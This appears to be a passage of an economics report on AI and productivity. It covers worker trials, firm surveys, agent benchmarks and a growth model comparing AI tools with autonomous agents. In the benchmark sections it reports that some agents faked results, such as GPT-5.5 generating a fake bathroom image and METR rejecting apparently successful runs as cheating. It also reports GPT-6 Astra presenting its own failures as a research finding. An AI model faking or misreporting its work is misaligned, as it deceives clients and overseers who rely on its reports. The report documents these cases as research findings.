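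The result changed with later models. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, in which ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the original group and 4% for the newcomers. The confidence intervals are wide, running from 38% faster to 9% slower for the original group and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the newcomers, so both results are consistent with no effect.

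The true gain was probably larger, because by then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours alone. The trial therefore left out the jobs where AI helped most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also discouraged some people from joining, and time was hard to measure when programmers ran several agents at once. METR thinks a speed-up is likely but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size.

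The trials are still useful for two reasons. The same people went from a measured slowdown to a probable speed-up in under a year, so a trial's estimate of time saved goes out of date quickly. Workers' own estimates can also be very wrong, and most evidence on time saved comes from asking workers.

### Which inputs are out of date

The 23% figure is the most outdated, because it describes systems that a firm had to build and install, whereas most firms now rent AI by subscription. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond and Duke University, in which the median large American firm expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median small firm $357. For an employee who earns $50,000, a $258 subscription pays for itself if it saves about half a percent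 of the working year. Firms that had not invested gave immature technology, untrained staff and privacy as their main reasons.

Replacing 23% with 80% and keeping Acemoglu's other inputs the same raises his estimate of the ten-year gain from 0.7% to 2.4%, which is still only about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

The 19.9% is also too low, because it reflects what language models could do in early 2023. They could draft a function but not open a project, change several files and run the tests. According to METR, one agent, Claude Code, was writing about 4% of all code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, by February 2026. The right figure for the tools of late 2026 is clearly higher, but it is uncertain because nobody has estimated it as carefully.

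The cost saving is the least straightforward of the three. On tasks that suit AI, current tools probably save more than the 27% Acemoglu assumed, but researchers have so far measured much smaller savings across everything an ordinary worker does.

### From the task to the payslip

The best evidence on ordinary work comes from Denmark. In late 2024, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, covering 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including accounting, teaching, journalism and programming. They then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

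*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports that chatbots saved their users 2.8% of working hours on average. Trials in the same occupations often show gains above 15%, partly because researchers tend to run trials in the jobs where AI helps most, and partly because many workers had neither the training nor the support that trial participants receive. The saving also depends on how much of the job a worker uses the chatbot for. A support worker answers customers all day, but a teacher who uses a chatbot for tasks that take up a tenth of the week, and does them in a quarter less time, saves 2.5% of the week.

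Even a 2.8% time saving matters for a country. If workers who earn a third of all American wages saved that much time, and labour receives 65% of income, Hulten's rule gives a gain of 0.33 × 0.028 × 0.65, or about 0.6%. Acemoglu expected only slightly more than that over a decade, and this gain would have come within two years of ChatGPT's launch. But the figure relies on workers' own estimates of the time they saved, and the gain depends on what they do with that time.

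The Danish answers are fairly encouraging on the second point. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, around 30% spent more time on the task they had sped up, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure. We can't tell from the survey whether the other tasks were as valuable.

None of this had measurably changed pay or hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) used records up to the end of 2024 to compare workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the study ruled out effects larger than 2%. The same was true of daily users. Employment of young workers had fallen in the exposed occupations, as it had in the United States, but it had fallen no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces.

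Chatbots could be saving workers time even if these records show no effect on earnings. In the earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that workers received only 3% to 7% of their productivity gains as higher pay. With time savings of 2.8%, that would raise earnings by between 0.1% and 0.2%, too little to detect even in these records. The records also end before coding agents came into wide use.

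### From the worker to the firm

Some of the time one worker saves becomes work for another. A programmer who writes code faster sends more of it to colleagues, who have to check it before it goes into the product. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that tracks the work of software teams. By May 2026 individuals were still producing more than before, but the time spent on reviews, the number of bugs per programmer and the number of failures per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. Checking had become the bottleneck, so a trial that timed only the writing of code would overstate the firm's gain.

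Firms report small effects. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives responded between November 2025 and January 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

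They did expect this to change, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% over the following three years. That is nearly half a percentage point a year, far above Acemoglu's estimate and within the OECD's range of 0.4 to 0.9 points for output per worker. But most of the people making this forecast had not yet seen any effect.

Baslandze and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect among American firms. They asked 734 finance executives how far AI had changed their firms' revenue and number of employees, and calculated that it had raised revenue per worker by about 0.6% in 2025. When asked directly about productivity, the executives reported an average gain of 1.8%, according to HR Dive. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference mostly reflects better quality and sales that have not yet come in. They may be right, but METR's programmers thought AI was making them more productive when it was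 not, so some of the 1.8% could be wishful thinking.

An average gain of 0.6% could also come from every firm gaining 0.6%, or from one in ten gaining 6% and the rest nothing. The second would fit better with what the executives in the four-country survey said.

The effects are probably small in part because many people use AI only lightly, which employers may be able to change. Humlum and Vestergaard found that in Danish workplaces that offered no encouragement, training or in-house chatbot, 41% of workers in the exposed occupations had used chatbots at work, but only 7% used them daily. Where employers offered all three, 28% used them daily, and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Workers who were already keen on AI may have ended up at firms that encourage it, so the comparison doesn't prove that the policies caused the whole difference.

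### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's rule counts cost savings on a fixed list of tasks, so it omits new tasks. In Denmark, about 17% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks where their employer promoted chatbots, and about 8% had where it did not. Some of this new work is productive, such as drafting marketing copy that nobody had time for before, but some exists only because other people use AI. Many teachers now spend time detecting homework written by chatbots, and one in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of them. Hulten's rule would count the time pupils save on homework but not the extra time teachers spend checking it. Humlum and Vestergaard classify 35% of the new AI-related work as checking quality, ethics or compliance.

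A calculation based on cost savings also leaves out new and better products. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, firms' productivity gains were associated with developing products and reaching more customers, and had no reliable link with cutting labour costs. The calculation could therefore miss most of the benefit. However, a firm that wins customers from a rival raises its own revenue per worker without adding to national output, so the national gain isn't simply the sum of the firms' gains.

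Larger gains may come from reorganising work. The first factories to install electric motors kept their old layout, with machines lined up along a central shaft that drove them all. Aghion and Bunel describe how the gains came when each machine had its own small motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line. An estimate of electricity's value based on how much cheaper it made turning the shaft would have been correct for that use, but small, because it left out the gains from the new layout. Most firms today use AI in roughly the way those first factories used electricity, to speed up one step in a process designed for people.

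Aghion and Bunel's estimate also leaves out AI's effect on research, so they say it may be a lower bound. Making a task cheaper raises output once, but if AI helps people find new ideas, productivity could keep growing faster for as long as the ideas keep coming. People still have to test those ideas. For example, a list of several million possible new materials is of little use until a laboratory has made some of them.

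The formula also assumes that a person still does each task, only faster. The support assistant raised output by 15%, but a member of staff still had to read its suggestions and send the reply in every conversation, which limited how many conversations the company could handle. Software that handles a conversation from start to finish saves nearly all the labour, and a company can run as many copies as it has computers for. If the labour saving in Aghion and Bunel's central estimate rose from 40% to 100%, the ten-year gain would rise from 6.8% to 17%. The approximation for small changes would also be inaccurate for a saving that large. The constant-elasticity formula, with σ at one half, gives 21%, even without counting the extra work that the copies could take on.

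## Agents: how much paid work they can finish

To handle a customer's complaint from start to finish, software has to look up the order, issue the refund and check that the refund went through. A language model only produces text, so developers put it inside a program, called a scaffold, that turns the text into actions. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or the company's customer database. The model writes a plan and a first action, such as searching for the order number. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to what the model reads next. The model checks the result and chooses another action. This repeats until the model marks the job as finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money.

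Agents can also use programs made for people. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes agents that take a screenshot, click or type something, and take another screenshot to see what changed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms and update customer records. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes.

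### Why small error rates matter

Long jobs are hard for agents because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single uncorrected error ruins the job, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step job succeeds about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
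| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can finish jobs ten times as long. Raising its accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it would go from usually failing a 100-step job to usually completing it.

Checking has a similar effect. Suppose the agent checks every step, notices nine out of ten of its errors and redoes those steps. About 0.1% of steps now contain an error that gets through, so the 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. Not counting the checks themselves, this adds about one step per job. The agent redoes much less work if it checks along the way than if it checks only at the end. With a perfect check after each step, it needs 101 steps on average, compared with 273 if it checks only at the end and starts again whenever it finds a mistake.

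Programming suits agents so well partly because automatic tests can show within seconds that an edit broke something. The agent can then undo the edit, which it can't do with a payment or an email to a customer.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work, and got better results by adding a second agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would. But automated reviewers also make mistakes. The Center built an automated judge, adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, and then tried it on newer ones. The judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%, so about two thirds or more of its approvals were wrong. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. A reviewer could catch this only by opening the 3D model and checking its geometry.

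A person can do the checking instead, but that takes time. Suppose checking takes a share c of the time the job would take by hand, and the person redoes the whole job whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average saving is p − c of the time the job would take by hand. If checking takes 10% of that time, an agent that succeeds 16% of the time saves only 6% of the labour, one that succeeds 41% of the time saves 31%, and one that succeeds 99% of the time saves 89%, with nearly all the remaining labour spent on checking. An impressive agent can therefore still save little work. This calculation is simplified, since a failed attempt may contain something useful and a hurried reviewer may miss a mistake.

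### METR's time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates agents by the length of the tasks they can do. METR has more than one hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it pays skilled professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. Agents then try each task six times. METR uses the results to estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, known as its 50% time horizon. The horizon is measured in human working time, and agents are usually several times faster when they succeed.

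GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The same source gives METR's estimate that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At that rate, it would reach around 60 hours by December 2026. But METR can't confirm this with its current tasks, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Its February progress report already described the task set as nearly saturated (METR, 2026).

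A 50% chance of success is too low for most paid work. If errors occurred at a constant rate, an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about four hours at 80% and ten minutes at 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

Error rates vary from task to task, however. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts therefore help less than they would if errors were independent. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, three attempts raise the overall chance of at least one success from 50% to 63%, rather than to 88%. A firm that learns which tasks an agent always gets right can delegate those and keep the others.

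The main weakness of METR's measure is that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. The people METR timed had no previous knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Some agents also cheat. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes.

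### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 mostly digital occupations in the industries that contribute most to American GDP, according to Epoch AI. An expert in the field compares a document, spreadsheet or presentation made by a model with one made by a professional, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In 2025 experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's in nearly half of the tasks, The Decoder reported. The best model in later results reached about 74%.

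The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, which gives models Elo ratings, as in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. With a gap that small, the leader would win about 51% of direct comparisons between the two. The ratings are useful for choosing a model, but they don't measure how many professional tasks a model can do.

GDPval gives a model one attempt, with no client to answer questions or ask for changes. OpenAI's estimate that models were about 100 times faster and cheaper than experts also leaves out the time people spend reviewing the work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize choosing the benchmark's fields by their share of GDP, because AI's impact is concentrated in a few of them. Their objection makes sense for comparing the most advanced models, but GDP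 shares are the right weights for estimating AI's effect on national output, as in Hulten's rule.

The Remote Labor Index is a stricter test made up of 240 real freelance projects, such as redesigning an engagement ring, animating an advertisement for a tree-care company or drawing a floor plan. Each comes with a brief, any files the client supplied and the finished work of a paid professional. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, says the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

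When the index came out in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, all of which were work that someone had paid for. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 later reached 21.25%, according to Scale Labs. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 (Hinchcliffe, *The Looming Labor Cliff*, 2026). That is a sixteenfold increase in about a year.

Agents did no worse on the projects that had taken people longer. They could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The time a task takes people, which METR uses as its measure, may therefore be a good guide to difficulty within programming but a poor one across different kinds of work. However, when Anthropic studied how people use Claude, it found that success fell as tasks got longer.

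Cost matters as well as the success rate. The July test allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 a project. Only 15.8% of projects succeeded, so if it had always spent the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950. At a 41.3% success rate, the cost would be about $360, still above the median price of $200. Actual spending was lower because many projects finished within the limit, but the client would also have to check which work was good.

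In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are too self-contained to show whether agents could take over a whole profession. The research group Epoch AI tested this more directly by giving agents its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, but that the group would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, and it presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

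Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that both models also failed to meet Epoch's standard for employees. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of 122 professional tasks, shows a similar gap between doing much of a job and finishing it. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leading agent, scores 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks.

This gap could make the economic effects arrive rather suddenly, one task at a time. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. A small improvement in quality was enough for Epoch to partly automate that step.

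### What people delegate

The Anthropic Economic Index measures how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) has Claude answer questions about anonymised records of its conversations, including how much autonomy the user gave it and whether it succeeded. The index separates automation, where a person delegates a task to Claude, from augmentation, where the person and Claude work on it together. Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation was slightly more common in February 2026 than three months earlier, both in the Claude app and among businesses that connect their software to Claude.

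Other data seem to show the opposite. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. The paper measures use in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and counts a response as agentic if it ended with the model using a tool. The agentic share of use rose from 12% in November 2025 to 45% in February 2026 and 77% in September.

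Both findings can be right. A typical agent request on OpenRouter uses about 48,000 tokens, against 9,000 for most other kinds of request, so a few long agent jobs can use more tokens than many short chatbot conversations. Also, when a programmer discusses every edit with a coding agent, the work counts as agentic on one measure and as augmentation on the other. Token counts are therefore a better guide to demand for computing than to how much work people have handed over to agents.

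The index covers only Claude's users, and Claude itself classifies the records. The records also usually end before anyone uses the work, so they can't show whether a client accepted it. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic added a survey of about 9,700 users, roughly half of whom said AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks. But Claude users aren't typical workers, and METR's trials with programmers showed that people can badly misjudge how AI affects their work.

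### Code and research at Anthropic

Agents have probably changed work most at the companies that make them. In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to the news site Infobae. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

A 45-fold increase in code doesn't mean a 45-fold increase in useful software, because engineers also decide what to build, review the results and find out why things break. If writing code used to take half their time and now took no time, they could finish about twice as much work, by the same arithmetic as for the economy as a whole. They could do more if agents also took over some of the reviewing, but more code means more to review.

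In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate. On the Remote Labor Index, an automated judge ranked models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the newest ones. If Anthropic's ratings have the same flaw, the rise is real but the 26% is too high, though even half that would be a big change in six months.

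### Freelancers and job advertisements

Freelance work should show the effects of agents early, because clients buy it one project at a time and can switch to agents without firing anyone. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. Education, experience and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while price became a better one.

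A 7% fall is modest for work that clients can easily move to AI. But the data end in March 2026, when the best agents could finish only about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. So most of the fall probably came from clients using chatbots to do small jobs themselves. AI has also created some freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours.

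Borri and colleagues have the most direct evidence of how agents affect ordinary employment. They measured American companies' exposure to agents by how much their shares tended to rise when the use of agents grew quickly, then compared job advertisements at more and less exposed companies. In September 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable agent. Over the next six months, advertisements grew 4.7% less at companies one standard deviation more exposed. The difference was about the same for non-senior jobs alone, and was not statistically significant for senior ones. Advertised wages did not fall.

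The two groups had shown no significant difference before the release, which supports the idea that agents caused the change. A company's exposure to AI in general also predicted little once the researchers accounted for agents. But share prices are an indirect measure, and the largest effect in the study's longer-run comparison was in health, which is odd because agents are used so heavily for programming. Comparing companies also can't show how many jobs the whole country lost, because workers may have found jobs elsewhere.

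### Young workers and rival explanations

The best-known study of young workers, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses American payroll records. Its first version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Employment of software developers of that age was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. Borri and colleagues note that the 2026 version attributes the weakness mainly to reduced hiring, which would be easy to miss in figures on layoffs.

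The timing also fits other explanations. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero in March 2022 to over 5% the following year, which made it expensive for technology companies to hire before they had the profits to cover it. Many had also overhired during the pandemic. American software vacancies on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't have started that decline.

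Brynjolfsson and his colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing workers within the same firm, whose employer faces the same interest rates for all of them. But a firm that needs to save money often stops hiring beginners first, and it may have over-hired programmers in particular. The Danish finding that young people's employment fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also counts against the AI explanation, though it predates the wide use of agents.

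Two other studies that Borri and colleagues cite show how AI could cut junior jobs without reducing overall employment much. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell at firms that had begun hiring people to integrate generative AI, compared with other firms. Hampole and colleagues found that AI reduced demand for the tasks it could do, but that the firms using it grew and moved workers to other tasks, which offset much of the loss.

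Interest rates and over-hiring probably explain much of the early fall in software jobs. They explain much less convincingly the change after September 2025, which followed the release of a better agent and was concentrated in junior jobs.

### Whether agents come out of the wage bill

The median large American firm expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, which is closer to the price of a software subscription than to the cost of a worker. That is too little to suggest that the typical large firm is moving money from wages to AI, as it would be if agents were replacing workers on a large scale. A few firms could be spending far more without changing the median, and software companies are the most likely to be among them.

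Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counted more than 100,000 job cuts that American companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, according to Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That number is small compared with the more than one million people whom American employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. The companies' explanations are also hard to verify. A company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales, or it may cut staff to pay for data centres, so that people lose their jobs because of AI before any agent can do the work.

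## Agents as extra workers: a growth model of tools against agents

A country can double its stock of AI chips in a year, which it can't do with its population. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* points out that if AI could fully replace workers, the workforce and the economy could therefore grow many times faster than they do now. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, builds this idea into a growth model and estimates what a country would lose by using AI only as a tool.

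The model compares two imagined futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems work without supervision, do any job at least as well as a person, and can multiply. Sytsma treats these as extremes and expects the real economy to fall between them.

### Output in the two worlds

In Tool World, output is

Y = K^α · (A · L_H)^(1−α)

and in Agent World it is

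Y = K^α · [A · (L_H + ω · L_AI)]^(1−α)

Y is output, K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, L_H is the number of human workers and L_AI is the number of agents. The exponent α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.35. The factor ω is the number of human workers that one agent equals, and it ranges from 1 to 10. An agent at the top of the range works around the clock and is about twice as productive per hour as a person.

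Suppose α is one third and a country with 100 million workers adds agents equal to another 100 million, which doubles its effective labour. If capital and technology stay the same, output rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 59%. Output grows less than labour because each worker, human or agent, now has half as much equipment. If the country doubles its capital as well, output doubles, and the country can repeat the process without any growth in its human population.

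In Tool World's formula, AI raises output only by helping researchers improve A, so the assistant that let support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour would add nothing. Leaving out such gains makes agents look better by comparison, but only slightly, because even Aghion and Bunel's central estimate for generative tools, 6.8% over ten years, is small compared with the differences the model produces.

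### From chips to agents

The number of agents is proportional to the stock of computing hardware, K_C:

L_AI = χ · K_C

Each year the economy spends a fixed share of GDP on new hardware, which gets 15% cheaper every year. The factor χ is the number of full-time agents that one unit of hardware supports. Sytsma's unit is the petaflop-day, a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second, and χ ranges from 0.00001 to 0.01. The top of the range corresponds to a common estimate of the human brain's computing power, 10^15 operations a second. An agent running at that speed for a working year of 2,087 hours uses about 87 petaflop-days, which puts χ at about 0.01. At the bottom of the range, an agent needs about a thousand times as much computation.

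From a date between 2026 and 2030, χ also rises as the price of hardware, P, falls:

χ(t) = χ₀ · (P₂₀₂₅ / P(t))^η

By 2045 hardware costs about 4% of its 2025 price. By then χ has risen 1.4-fold if η is 0.1, its lowest value, and 26-fold if η is 1. Sytsma calls this self-replication, though the feedback comes only through GDP. Agents raise output, and a share of the extra output buys hardware for more agents. The number of agents doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the equation.

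### The equation for new ideas

Technology improves through research. The report prints the equation as

Ȧ = λ · R^β · A^φ

where Ȧ is the yearly increase in technology, R is research effort and λ is a constant. Sytsma sets β at 1 and φ at 0.45, and explains that a positive φ means ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. The printed equation has the opposite meaning, because a positive exponent on A makes each researcher produce more when there is already more knowledge. The explanation fits this form:

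Ȧ/A = λ · R · A^(−φ)

The left side is now the growth rate of technology, and the exponent has a minus sign, as in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which Sytsma relies on. With φ at 0.45, the misprint changes the numbers little, because the growth rate also falls as A rises in the printed version, with an exponent of −0.55 instead of −0.45. But the misprint reverses the effect of another input, which lets φ rise or fall by up to 0.03 as agents take over research.

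The value of φ is a bigger problem. At 0.45, each doubling of technology cuts the growth that a given research effort produces by 27%. Sytsma takes this value from Bloom and colleagues, but their estimate for the whole American economy is 3.4, at which each doubling cuts that growth by 91%. Among industries with rising research, their only estimate well below one is 0.2, for computer chips.

In their equation, long-run productivity growth equals the growth rate of research effort divided by φ. The number of human researchers in Sytsma's model grows by about 2.4% a year, which would eventually raise productivity by 5.3% a year without any AI, compared with an American average of about 1.5%. If φ were 3.4, productivity would grow by 0.7% a year. The model therefore probably exaggerates what agents would add through research.

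### Results of the simulations

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World, with a median difference of 2.6 points. By 2045, its economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's.

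That average multiple is much higher than the multiple in a typical run. Compounding the two median growth rates over twenty years makes Agent World's economy only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's. The average is higher because in some runs Agent World's economy ends up several orders of magnitude larger. A single run in which it was a thousand times as large would raise the average of 1,000 runs by about one.

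The summaries of the result also differ. Sytsma's web page gives both "nearly four times" and 3.6 times, while the report's conclusion gives roughly three times. The results table supports 3.55 times Tool World and 3.68 times an economy without AI.

Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma attributes this to scarce, inefficient agents in those runs. The equations may also contribute. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, but the formula for Agent World leaves out this boost and only adds agents, so an economy with very few agents does less research than one with good tools. Real firms with agents would keep their tools, so tools alone should lead to faster growth even less often in practice.

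### The inputs that drive the result

To find out which inputs mattered most, Sytsma shuffled each input's values across the runs and measured how much worse a statistical model then predicted the growth gap. The number of agents per unit of hardware, χ, mattered most. The share of GDP spent on hardware and the productivity of agents in research also mattered a great deal, while productivity in ordinary work, ω, mattered much less.

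Sytsma's range for hardware spending runs from 0.3% to 10% of GDP. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts AI investment at 1.8% of American GDP in 2026 and forecasts 2.8% for 2028. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, uses a narrower definition and finds about 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026. According to Goldman Sachs, investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at between 2% and 5% of GDP. About half of Sytsma's range is above the highest of those peaks, and the model keeps spending at that level for twenty years.

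The model seems to understate how fast costs are falling, at least for now. Even with η at 1, the cost of running an agent falls by only 28% a year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. That pace can't continue for two decades, and the Federal Reserve (2026) already describes high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, as an increasingly binding constraint.

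Even so, there may soon be enough hardware for a very large number of agents. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once, using the most advanced models. The higher figure is about the size of the American workforce, and agents can work around the clock. If each agent matched a human worker, the model's boom could begin long before 2045.

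### Why growth jumps when agents do most of the research

Agent World gains little in runs where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, but growth rises sharply once their share passes 90%. The report gives three figures for the gain by 2045: more than 15 percentage points a year in the introduction, at least 25 in the key findings and more than 30 in the discussion of the plotted results. None of its tables includes the gain.

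Sytsma attributes the jump to ideas getting harder to find as knowledge accumulates, which only a huge research workforce can overcome. But much of the jump comes from measuring agents by their share of the workforce. If the number of human researchers is fixed and an agent is as productive as a person, a 50% share of agents means twice as much research as with no agents, 90% means ten times as much and 99% means a hundred times. Raising the share from 50% to 90% therefore multiplies research effort by five, compared with only 1.8 for a rise from 10% to 50%. The group above 90% also includes economies with thousands of agents for every human researcher.

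A country couldn't gain 30 points of growth just by replacing its last human researchers. The runs with many agents in research also have plentiful hardware, which supplies agents for ordinary work too. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most of the value will come from this ordinary work. An AI that could do a researcher's entire job could also do most other jobs, so it would be spreading through the rest of the economy by then. Epoch AI's historical evidence, according to the summary and critique *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, is that research and development contributed only about a fifth of past growth in labour productivity.

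### Testing the assumptions

The model's wage results depend heavily on its assumption that agents and people are perfect substitutes. In the worked example, where agents double effective labour and capital stays the same, human wages fall by 21%. If capital then doubles too, wages return to their old level, and the owners of the agents and machines receive all the extra output. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses nearly the same production function but lets the elasticity of substitution vary. In that version, AI raises wages if the elasticity between people and AI is below 1/α, or about 2.9 with Sytsma's value of α. Agents could therefore be fairly good substitutes for people and still raise wages. Sytsma accepts that growth would probably be much slower if people and agents were complements, because the number of people would again limit output.

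The floor on ω makes every agent at least as productive as a worker, but this restricts the model less than it seems to. In the production formula, halving each agent's productivity has the same effect as halving the number of agents, and the range for χ already allows for very few. However, a single number can't describe an agent that does part of a job very well and the rest not at all. Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work showed that agents can do much of a job without finishing it, and adding more copies of the same agent wouldn't solve that. Models with bottleneck tasks, covered in the section on AGI, handle this case better.

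Sytsma also assumes that firms can adopt agents at no cost. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) argues that rebuilding workflows around agents takes time, because agents need data and software they can read, and firms need ways to hold someone accountable for what agents do. A later paper by Sytsma (2025), *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, makes a similar point, citing electricity and the internet as precedents. If the median gains began five years late, Agent World's lead in 2045 would shrink from about 65% to 46%. The actual drop would be larger, because growth in the model is fastest in the final years.

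The last major assumption is that developers have solved AI's safety problems, so that agents reliably do what people want. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that as people become less able to check AI's work, they rely more on AI to monitor itself, which makes the hazards worse. Even agents that never cause a disaster need some checking, but the model includes no labour for this.

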